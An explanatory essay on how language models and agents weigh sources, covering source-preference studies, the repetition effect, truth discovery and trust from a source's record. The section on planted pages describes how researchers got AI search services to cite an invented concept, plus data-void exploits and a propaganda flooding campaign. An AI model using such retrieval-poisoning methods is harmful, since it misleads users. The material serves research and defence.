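Models started with a wrong answer in about 64% of the trials. When they changed it, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. They made the best use of outside figures on the question sets where their own answers were already most accurate. A model is least able to tell a good figure from a bad one where it has gaps in its knowledge, which people often recommend filling with web search.

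### Asking models to consider the source

The researchers tried four longer prompts. One asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering and to update more for reliable outlets. This raised source discernment to 0.089, compared with 0.03 overall, but the effect was still very weak.

The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so they contained some information about reliability. The correlation between a model's own rating and the size of its update was 0.46, so updates only partly followed the ratings. If reliability affected updates only through these ratings, we would expect a source discernment of very roughly $0.41 \times 0.46 \approx 0.19$, but the actual figure was less than half that.

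A prompt that framed the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made models update too much and abandon more correct answers. Asking a model to first check whether its original answer was correct made it better at defending correct answers, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two of the truth-related measures. None of these prompts fixes every problem, but they are easy to add.

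### Government, newspaper, neighbour

Models give more weight to the kind of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a person's date of birth. Both versions were equally plausible, and neither could have been in any model's training data. The sources, also invented, included government agencies, newspapers with names like "The [place] Herald", ordinary people, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

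The model had to choose between the two versions. If $C$ is the prompt without sources and $C'$ the same prompt with them, the preference for the source of version A is

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

For example, if the model gives A a 50% probability without sources and 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, $SP$ is 12 percentage points in favour of the agency. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever option comes first or last.

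The models generally preferred governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. Every model that preferred X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

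No set of facts can show that this order is right. Schuster and colleagues say that no perfect ranking exists without context, and mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. They add that outside interests can capture governments, and that marginalized people may know more about some matters than the institutions that speak for them.

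### Saying it twice

Models stopped preferring institutions when a weaker source's table appeared more than once. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
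| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

Two separate sources can be better evidence than one, so some shift would be reasonable in the first and third cases. But the models responded mainly to the repeated text, not to how many people had given it. When one user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, although the second copy contained no new evidence. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government's. People have a similar weakness. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

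Telling models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repetition. Let $f_t$ be the original model, which stays fixed, and $f_s$ the copy in training. If $U$ is a prompt without repetition and $R$ the same prompt with one table repeated, the copy learns by minimising

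$$0.2\, D\bigl(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\bigr) + 0.8\, D\bigl(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\bigr),$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second makes it answer the repeated prompt as the original answered the plain one.

Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source faced an unattributed claim. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. It had trained only on newspapers and ordinary people, so what it learned carried over to governments and social media. However, the repeated copies in these tests were identical tables about invented facts. Web copies of a story usually differ in wording and headline, and nobody has shown that the method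 works on those.

### Booking.com and Expedia

Models distinguish an invented newspaper from an invented stranger, but hardly distinguish a reliable real newspaper from an unreliable one. Yet in experiments with agents, which are models that search and choose on a user's behalf, models have strong preferences between real sources of the same type. The idea that models have learned the broad reputations of types of source, but little about individual outlets, therefore does not fully explain the results.

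Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements but came from different sites. To remove the effect of position, they rotated each list so that every result appeared once in each position.

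A simple selection rate would favour a site whose competitors happened to be weak. Song and colleagues therefore estimated a rating $\beta$ for each site that takes its opponents into account, much as chess ratings do. Compared with an average site, the preference for a site is

$$\tau = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{e^{\beta} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta/2}},$$

where $\nu$ reflects how often the agent treats two results alike by choosing both or neither. If $e^\beta$ is 1.5 and $\nu$ is 2, $\tau$ is about 0.10, so the agent should choose that site's results ten percentage points more often than an average site's.

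Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. Among the four most common sites in each field, the median preference was +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. Most models favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, another hotel booking site. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

These preferences could outweigh the user's request. In one comparison, the better result met every requirement the worse one did, plus one more. When the agent chose only one result, it chose the worse one a median of 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

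Song and colleagues also relabelled identical results, and models chose them more often under a favoured site's name. Differences the requirements didn't capture, such as clearer descriptions, therefore can't fully explain the preferences. Hiding the names weakened them.

Khan et al. found similar preferences among news outlets, academic journals and shops when the content attached to each name was equivalent. The preferences depended on context. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, which is sensible. Other preferences were harder to defend. Some models favoured news sources with fewer followers on social media, and a source's age could count differently depending on whether the prompt gave its years in existence or its founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking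 service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. A model that relies on how a name is written may also mistake an impostor with a similar name for the real source.

Models have learned to prefer certain names, but those preferences only loosely match published reliability. This may explain the conflicting results, as may differences between the tasks. Khan et al. and Schuster and colleagues gave models equally good alternatives, so little besides the source distinguished them. In the trials with numerical questions, a model already had an answer, and the outlet's figure was often two or three times too large, which may have mattered more than who gave it. Researchers could separate these explanations by making models choose between equally plausible figures from the same 132 outlets.

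Training can create preferences for particular sources. Song and colleagues trained agents on pairs of better and worse results. When one site supplied the better result more often, the agents learned to favour that site, and balancing the pairs could weaken an existing preference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models came to favour one random tag in a similar way. Favouring a site helps as long as it keeps supplying better results more often, but it misleads the agent when a normally good site has a bad result.

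Missing information also affects agents' preferences for particular sources. If a listing doesn't say whether a hotel allows pets, an agent may fill the gap with what it associates with the site. Song and colleagues reduced the preferences by supplying the missing details or by prompting agents not to rely on such assumptions. Khan et al. had little success with instructions to disregard sources altogether.

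### Planted pages

People who want to influence chatbots can exploit these habits. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes how several popular chatbots came to tell users about bixonimania, a skin condition a researcher had invented.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how easily someone without special access could do this. They first recorded 17,211 citations from ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and several Chinese services. On the service whose citations were most concentrated, 20 websites supplied 71% of them. Some frequently cited sites let anyone publish. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

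The researchers then posted articles about a concept they had made up. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited them. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a site that a service often cited had more effect than over 20 matching posts on sites it rarely cited. After a week, no service had cited any of the 40 posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves. They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company published 13 posts, and one service cited one of them within an hour.

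An invented concept is the easiest target because no other page contradicts the planted one. Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the search tools mostly didn't pick up the researchers' other topics. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably manipulate any answer they like.

A data void is a subject on which little reliable material exists. It may be a newly coined term, an old one that serious writers have dropped, or a breaking story that reporters haven't yet covered. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, identified 56 data voids and published a page on each. The page turned up in 31% of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, nearly always with a link. The figure rose to 42% when the page was on an established website or the researchers had submitted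 it to search engines. A sceptical tone in the user's question helped only slightly, and only 27% of the answers that used the page's content included a warning about it.

Weighing sources better would not completely solve this problem. If a search returns only one relevant page, the model has nothing to weigh it against. It would need to detect that the evidence is limited and report this in its answer, which is closer to abstaining than to choosing between sources.

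The best-known real campaign relies on quantity. Pravda, a network of about 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It writes nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that in a NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest. The network had published about 3.6 million articles, and some analysts concluded that it was trying to influence chatbots, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

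Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, arguing that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites mainly because nobody else has covered the story. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The two audits used different prompts at different times, so the gap between 33.5% and 5% doesn't show which explanation is right. Corrections may also have appeared between the audits. In an informal test described by UTS, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checkers.

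The experiments suggest how both explanations could be partly right. Schuster and colleagues showed that repetition sways a model when several copies of a claim are in its prompt, but the search has to retrieve those copies first. Liu and colleagues' 40 uncited blog posts show that publishing many copies may not be enough to get them retrieved. Publishing millions of articles probably has the most effect on subjects where the search finds little else.

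### Who rates the raters?

Every claim here that an outlet is reliable or unreliable depends on somebody's ratings. Staff at organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check assess whole websites, considering, for example, whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a composite of several such ratings, which Hause Lin, Jana Lasser and others published in 2023. The composite uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between outlets.

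How much it captures depends on how far the raters agree. If $n$ raters' scores are on the same scale and every pair has the correlation $r$, the composite is simply their average, and its share of the total variation is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}.$$

The first principal component would explain 84% of the variance in five raters' scores if every pair of raters had a correlation of 0.8, and 20% if the raters were uncorrelated. Lin and colleagues titled their article *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, and Ashkinaze and colleagues take the broad agreement as a sign that the ratings share an underlying signal.

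Agreement among raters doesn't show what their ratings measure, because the raters may share a bias that averaging can't remove. American conservatives accuse raters, particularly NewsGuard, of marking down right-wing outlets, which NewsGuard denies. Ashkinaze and colleagues told their survey participants that the composite rating isn't one-sided because it correlates with the judgements of bipartisan panels.

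That is relevant evidence, but a high correlation can coexist with a considerable bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that outlets' true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points and is unrelated to their politics. Raters get everything right except that they deduct 10 points from every outlet on one side, which makes up half of the total. Their scores would still have a correlation of

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.97$$

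with true quality. A lower average for one side doesn't prove bias either, because its outlets may really be less accurate. Deciding between the two would require checking the outlets' individual claims, preferably with checkers who can't see which outlet made each one. Models' own preferences raise the same question. Khan et al. found that preferences for particular outlets help to explain why earlier studies saw models recommend left-leaning news, but whether that is a fault depends partly on how accurate those outlets are.

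Bias in the composite ratings would justify the models' behavior in the main experiment only if the models were following a better standard, and the experiment gives no sign of one. But developers should still limit how they use the ratings, because a model trained to follow them would inherit any bias they contain, and whoever produced them would gain influence over a great many answers.

A single score per outlet is also crude. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that Drugs.com deserves more trust on medicines than on films, and that nobody has published ratings by subject on a large scale. A composite score of 0.7, the line between high and low reliability in their experiment, doesn't mean that 70% of an outlet's claims are true, so a model can't simply use the score as the outlet's reliability in Bayes' rule.

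## Working out reliability from a source's record

The outlet ratings in the previous section came from people who assess whole websites. Another way to rate a source is to check its claims and count how many are true. But that requires correct answers to check against, and a system that already had all of them wouldn't need the source.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) looked for a way round this problem in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They scored 119 million web pages by how often their facts seemed to be correct, using evidence mostly from the pages themselves. Search engines had traditionally judged pages by outside signals such as links. PageRank, the best-known measure, gives a page a high score if many other pages link to it, particularly pages that score highly themselves. Links mostly measure popularity, and gossip sites are often popular.

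### Two rounds of truth discovery

The general method is called truth discovery. A claim is more likely to be true if reliable sources make it, and a source is more likely to be reliable if its claims are true. Since neither is known at the start, the method starts with equal trust in every source, estimates which claims are probably true, uses those estimates to rescore the sources, and repeats.

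Suppose five websites answer six yes-or-no questions about a town. All the figures here are invented.

| Website | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Starting score | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
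| D | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| E | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

In the first round, every site has a score of 0.8, so each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4. On each of the first five questions, four sites say yes and one says no. The odds are $4^4$ to 4, or 64 to 1, which makes "yes" about 98.5% likely. On the sixth question, three sites say no and two say yes, so "no" is 80% likely. A site's new score is the average probability of its answers. A agreed with the majority on the first five questions and with the minority on the sixth, so its new score is $(5 \times 0.985 + 0.2)/6 \approx 0.85$.

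In the second round, an answer from A or B multiplies the odds by about 5.8, one from C or D by 1.7 and one from E by 3.8. On the sixth question, "yes" now has a weight of $5.8^2 \approx 34$ and "no" has $1.7^2 \times 3.8 \approx 11$. "Yes" is therefore about 75% likely, although most of the sites answered "no". The answers from C, D and E count for less because those sites disagreed with everyone else on other questions.

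Many questions have more than two possible answers. If a question has $n$ wrong answers and source $s$ has accuracy $A_s$, the probability of an answer $v$ is

$$P(v) = \frac{\prod_{s \in S(v)} \frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}}{\sum_{v'} \prod_{s \in S(v')} \frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}},$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of sources that give the answer $v$. Agreement counts for more when $n$ is large, because two sources that make separate mistakes will seldom make the same one.

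The idea is older than the web. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) applied it to patient records, which contain measurement errors. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm also alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the observers' accuracy, and they describe it as slow but sure.

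With yes-or-no questions, the data alone can't show whether the estimated answers are right or all reversed. If we swapped every estimated answer and replaced each accuracy of 0.95 with 0.05, the result would fit the table equally well. We resolve this by starting with a score of 0.8, which assumes that sources are usually right. Burns and colleagues' truth probe had the same ambiguity about which end of its direction meant "true".

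### Errors on the page and errors in reading it

Before comparing pages, Google's system used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn their text into statements such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Extractors make mistakes. For example, one might take "A, the president of B" to mean that A is a citizen of B, which is wrong when B is a company. Such mistakes were far more common than false statements on the pages themselves, so a system that attributed every false statement to the page would rate many accurate pages as unreliable.

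Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Because some of the extractors are poor, the five together produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", which looks like a tie.

The system estimates two figures for each extractor. $R$ is the chance that it reports a statement the page makes, and $Q$ is the chance that it reports one the page doesn't make. The evidence that the page makes a statement changes by $\ln(R/Q)$ when an extractor reports it and by $\ln\frac{1-R}{1-Q}$ when the extractor doesn't. The best of the five has an $R$ of 0.99 and a $Q$ of 0.01, so the evidence rises by 4.6 if it reports the statement and falls by 4.6 if it doesn't. A report from a poor extractor, with an $R$ of 0.33 and a $Q$ of 0.22, adds only 0.4.

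On one of the two Kenyan pages, that poor extractor alone reports "USA". Three better ones don't, and the fifth is so unreliable that its silence counts for nothing. The total is

$$0.4 - 4.6 - 0.7 - 4.5 = -9.4,$$

or odds of about 12,000 to 1 against the page having said "USA". The system concludes that the extractor misread the page.

Once the misreadings are removed, four pages give "USA" and two give "Kenya". If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong nationalities, each page multiplies the weight of the nationality it gives by $10 \times 0.6/0.4 = 15$. The weights are $15^4$ for "USA", $15^2$ for "Kenya" and 1 for each of the nine nationalities nobody mentioned, so "USA" is 99.5% likely. The full system repeatedly estimates what each page says, which facts are true, how accurate each page is and how accurate each extractor is.

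### What the scores showed

The researchers ran the system on 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Over a billion of those pages yielded only one statement each, far too few to judge a page's reliability. When a source had fewer than five statements, one version of the system combined it with related sources, first with pages that gave the same kind of fact on the same site and then, if necessary, with the rest of the site.

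To check the results, Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts, and simple rules such as rejecting any claim that an athlete weighed over 1,000 pounds. They labeled 1.3 billion statements as true or false this way, and 11.5% were true. The table gives the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the system's probabilities.

| Version of the system | Every source starts with the same trust | Starting trust based on known facts |
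|---|---|---|
| Reading errors not separated | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Reading errors separated | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| Separated, with small sources combined | 0.090 | 0.059 |

Giving every statement a probability of 11.5% would have scored about 0.10. When all sources started with equal trust, only the version that combined small sources did better, and only slightly. All the versions were still better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones. Starting from known facts helped considerably more than either improvement to the model, but some of this gain may be misleading because Freebase supplied both the known facts and most of the marking.

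The researchers also checked by hand 100 randomly chosen sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films can earn an excellent record by stating that each film is in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5, so the method found many accurate sites that few people link to. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but the method put all 15 in the bottom half for accuracy. The hand check covered only high-scoring sites, so it supports the high scores more than the low ones.

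### When one source copies another

In the first section, a source that is right 80% of the time raised the probability of a claim from 30% to 63%, and a second, independent source of the same quality raised it to about 87%. If the second source had copied the first, it would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the probability would have stayed at 63%. A source that copies half the time and otherwise works independently would repeat 90% of the first source's true affirmations and 60% of its false ones, so its agreement would raise the probability to about 72%.

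Copying can also change the result of truth discovery. In the invented table, A and B gave the same six answers. If B copied A, B should not count as a second source. Without B, the method gives "no" a 77% probability on the sixth question after two rounds.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* treats pages as independent, because nobody had a way to detect copying among billions of them. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, had already shown how to detect copying on a smaller scale in 2009. Their example has five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, adding a few mistakes of their own. A simple vote is wrong about three of the five scientists, because the third source's errors get three votes each. Scoring the sources by accuracy without accounting for copying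 makes the results worse, because the third and fourth sources agree with the majority most often and so appear the most accurate.

The clue to copying is a shared error. There is only one right answer, so good sources will often agree on it without any contact, but two sources that work separately will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. The chance that two independent sources give the same wrong answer is $0.2^2/100 = 0.0004$. For a copier and its original, it is

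$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.16,$$

which is 400 times as high. By the same reasoning, a shared right answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying, and a disagreement is one-fifth as likely. One shared error therefore says more about copying than dozens of shared right answers.

Detecting copying depends on knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing which sources are copying, so the method estimates both in the same loop. In the example with five sources, the first source's estimated accuracy rose from 52% after one round to 97% after eleven, while the third's fell from 53% to 40%.

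Dong and colleagues tried the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, which covered 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the names on the covers.

| Method | Author lists that were right |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Vote discounted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with some credit for similar answers | 89% |

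A shop that many others copy isn't necessarily reliable. A vote among the ten shops with the largest number of likely copiers was right only 58% of the time.

The researchers also simulated attackers who agreed on a false value and tried to make it win against 25 other sources. Even 1,000 attackers failed if the rest copied everything from their leader, because the copying was obvious. If the copiers filled in half of their other entries at random, six attackers were enough. Four were enough if the leader was right about everything else and the rest copied the leader 80% of the time. However, such a group needed more than 700 members to falsify five values, because each extra lie weakened its record. A source with an excellent record can therefore get away with one lie much more easily than with several.

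False stories do spread this way. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention an obituary of Steve Jobs published while he was alive and reports of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. In these cases, some accurate sources remained for comparison. But if nearly every source repeats an old misconception, truth discovery will accept it and lower the scores of the few sources that reject it. Detecting copiers may not help, because people can learn the same misconception separately and the method will count it as a shared right answer.

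So some facts have to be checked by other means, as the researchers did with the book covers. Not every fact needs checking, because each checked fact affects the score of every source that has stated it, and those scores affect the probability of many other claims. But this can correct a misconception only if the sources that repeat it also tend to be wrong about the checked facts.

### How a novice can judge an expert

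In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from somebody who is only pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a modern version of the question, in which a novice hears two experts disagree about a subject and has no opinions of their own to judge them by. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
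- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

It is hard for a novice to judge an expert's arguments directly because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric. They belong to the experts' field, and the novice has no way to tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and fluency are weaker evidence because practice in debating can produce them without any knowledge of the subject.

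Goldman contrasts esoteric statements with exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can check, either immediately or later. Being able to check exoteric statements makes a source's record useful to someone outside the field. A novice may not be able to follow an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

Counting experts runs into the problem of copying again. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's own word, just as more people repeating a rumour add none to the first person's. The philosopher Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that agreement between sources that aren't independent can still be evidence. For example, the half-copying source above raised the claim's probability from 63% to 72%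 by agreeing with it, because that source was less likely to repeat a false claim than a true one. Dong and colleagues discount copiers' votes without ignoring them, since a copier may have verified some of what it copied.

### Whether language models use a record

A language model that works with other models, or searches the same sites repeatedly, could keep track of which ones have been right. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested in *Epistemic Context Learning* whether models do this when given the record. Each model saw five earlier questions with its peers' answers, then a new question with the peers' new answers. The first experiments used two peers, one always right and one always wrong.

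The history didn't show which of the old answers were right, so the model had to judge them from its own knowledge, as experts do when they assess one another in Goldman's account. This can work when the model knows the answers to the old questions but not to the new one. It would mislead a model whose own beliefs were wrong, as could also happen when a model checks an implanted belief against its other beliefs.

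Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, with rewards for correct final answers on mathematics and programming problems. Seeing peers' answers usually helped, but that didn't show that the models were using the peers' records. So the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, making the peer with the perfect record wrong and the other one right. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly. Instead, over eight comparisons, the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 10.8 percentage points to a rise of 8.2. The models had mostly learned to judge the new answers and ignore the records.

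The models also relied too much on their peers. Qwen2.5-3B solved 64.9% of the mathematics problems when it trained and worked alone. The version trained with peers' answers solved only 5.4% when both peers were wrong.

The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been. It then sees the new question, the new answers and its summary. Because the model can't see the new answers during the first step, they can't influence its estimate of each peer's reliability. Even without extra training, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7%, and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5%.

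Qwen2.5-3B reached 89.2% accuracy on programming when its training included an additional reward for naming the reliable peer in the first step, compared with 75.7% when it was trained on final answers in a single step. The gain depended on the order of the steps. When the researchers added the same reward to single-step training, accuracy fell to 55.4%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from superficial features of the new answers.

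Larger models could use the two-step method without training. The next table shows results on 90 exam questions, where one of four peers was always right and the other three gave deliberately wrong answers. Only the two Qwen models had extra training.

| Model | Sees new answers but no history | Trust first, answer second | The same, with the reliable peer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
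| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The drop in the last column shows that the models now used the record. Following a peer that has been right five times out of five is good reasoning, even when it fails. But the drop also shows what an attacker could gain by building up a good record and then lying once, as in the simulations with false values. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. As a partial remedy, they had models work out their own answer first and consider it alongside the others. On 40 hard science questions where all four peers were wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 35% to 55%, compared with 90% when it worked alone.

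Most real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the peers were four ordinary models of different strengths, the two-step method still tended to help, but the gains were smaller and less consistent. Some of the strongest models did slightly worse with it than on their own.

### Two forecasters in a river village

The peers in those experiments answered the same kind of question throughout. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) uses questions that change subject. Models read about Harrow, an invented village where Oren and Teo predict each week whether the river will rise or fall. A log lists their forecasts and the actual results for 20 weeks. One forecaster was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, with Oren and Teo in each role equally often.

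The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely claims were when one forecaster or the other endorsed them. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others were paired natural and spiritual explanations of local events. For example, a summer fever came either from the goat pens on the east bank or from the spirits of the burial ground. The table shows how many points higher models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it. The last column gives the rating for spiritual claims that nobody endorsed.

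| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Spiritual claims, no endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

All six models used the record when judging new forecasts. A standard estimate of reliability from $k$ successes in $n$ attempts is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which avoids treating a short perfect record as proof that a source is always right. It gives 19/22, or about 86%, for the better forecaster and 50% for the other. If the river was equally likely to rise or fall, the gap should be about 36 points. Sonnet's and Qwen's gaps were close to that, and Llama's was well below it.

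Five models also extended the record to natural causes. Only Llama barely did so. None of them extended it much to spiritual causes.

Bayes' rule suggests that the models' low initial ratings of spiritual claims aren't enough to explain why endorsements had so little effect. If the better forecaster were 86% reliable about spirits as well, an endorsement should raise a claim from 5% to about 24%, a gap of 19 points. The gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 were less than 4 points. A low starting point could explain Qwen's result, since Qwen gave these claims no chance.

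Guan tested this explanation by asking the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the ratings of unendorsed spiritual claims to between 26 and 63. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the record still added 25 to 27 points to natural claims and only 5 to 9 to spiritual ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen, while the record hardly changed Llama's ratings of either kind of claim. The models may have been playing the part of believers in this condition. Every model except Sonnet also answered each prompt only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

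### How far a record should carry

Someone who predicts river levels well probably observes the river carefully, which is some reason to trust them about floods and fords, less reason to trust them about a fever, and seemingly no reason to trust them about ghosts. The five models' behaviour therefore seems broadly sensible, although Guan never reveals the true causes, so we can't tell from the study whether the models' trust made them more accurate. DeepSeek rated real-world religious claims, including some about God and the afterlife, 31.5 points higher when the better river forecaster endorsed them, which is difficult to defend.

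The forecasters' claims about their methods also mattered. When the better forecaster claimed to get the forecasts from a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave that forecaster's record less weight on natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same. This can be reasonable. The log is evidence that the forecasts are good, whatever their source, but a forecaster who is wrong about where they come from may also be wrong about what causes a fever. In the ordinary version of the task, crediting a spirit gave the forecaster almost no extra trust about spirits. In the version where the village has real spirits, forecasts that really came from one would be relevant to questions about spirits, but only Sonnet clearly trusted the forecaster more on those questions. The effect of the record on spiritual claims rose from 3.0 points to 14.4 in that model.

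The same problem arises for websites. A site's record on medicines is the best guide to its next claim about medicines, but that record may contain only a few checked facts, whereas its record on everything else may contain thousands. Statisticians often compromise by combining the two. If a site has been right about $k$ of $n$ facts on the subject in question and has an accuracy of $R$ elsewhere, its estimated reliability on the subject is

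$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + sR}{n + s},$$

where $s$ is the number of facts on the subject that the rest of the record is worth. Suppose a site is right about 95% of films but only two of four medicines. With $s$ at 0, its estimated reliability on medicines is 50%. With $s$ at 4 it is about 73%, and with $s$ at 40 it is 91%, so the estimate depends heavily on how similar we think the two subjects are. Google's system used a cruder rule. When it combined small sources, a site's facts about birthplaces and dates of birth went into a single record, as though they were equally good evidence about each other.

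It may be right to generalize more broadly from a source's bad record than from a good one. Guan cites research by Koenig and Jaswal (2011) in which children extended their trust in an expert narrowly but their distrust of an incompetent speaker broadly. This could be reasonable, because someone who gets easy facts wrong may be careless about everything, whereas getting hard facts right may only reflect study of that one subject.

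Developers could estimate $s$ from sources with long records on both subjects. If sites that are accurate about films are usually accurate about medicines too, $s$ should be large. For subjects on which nobody can check the answers, developers have to choose $s$ by judgement instead.
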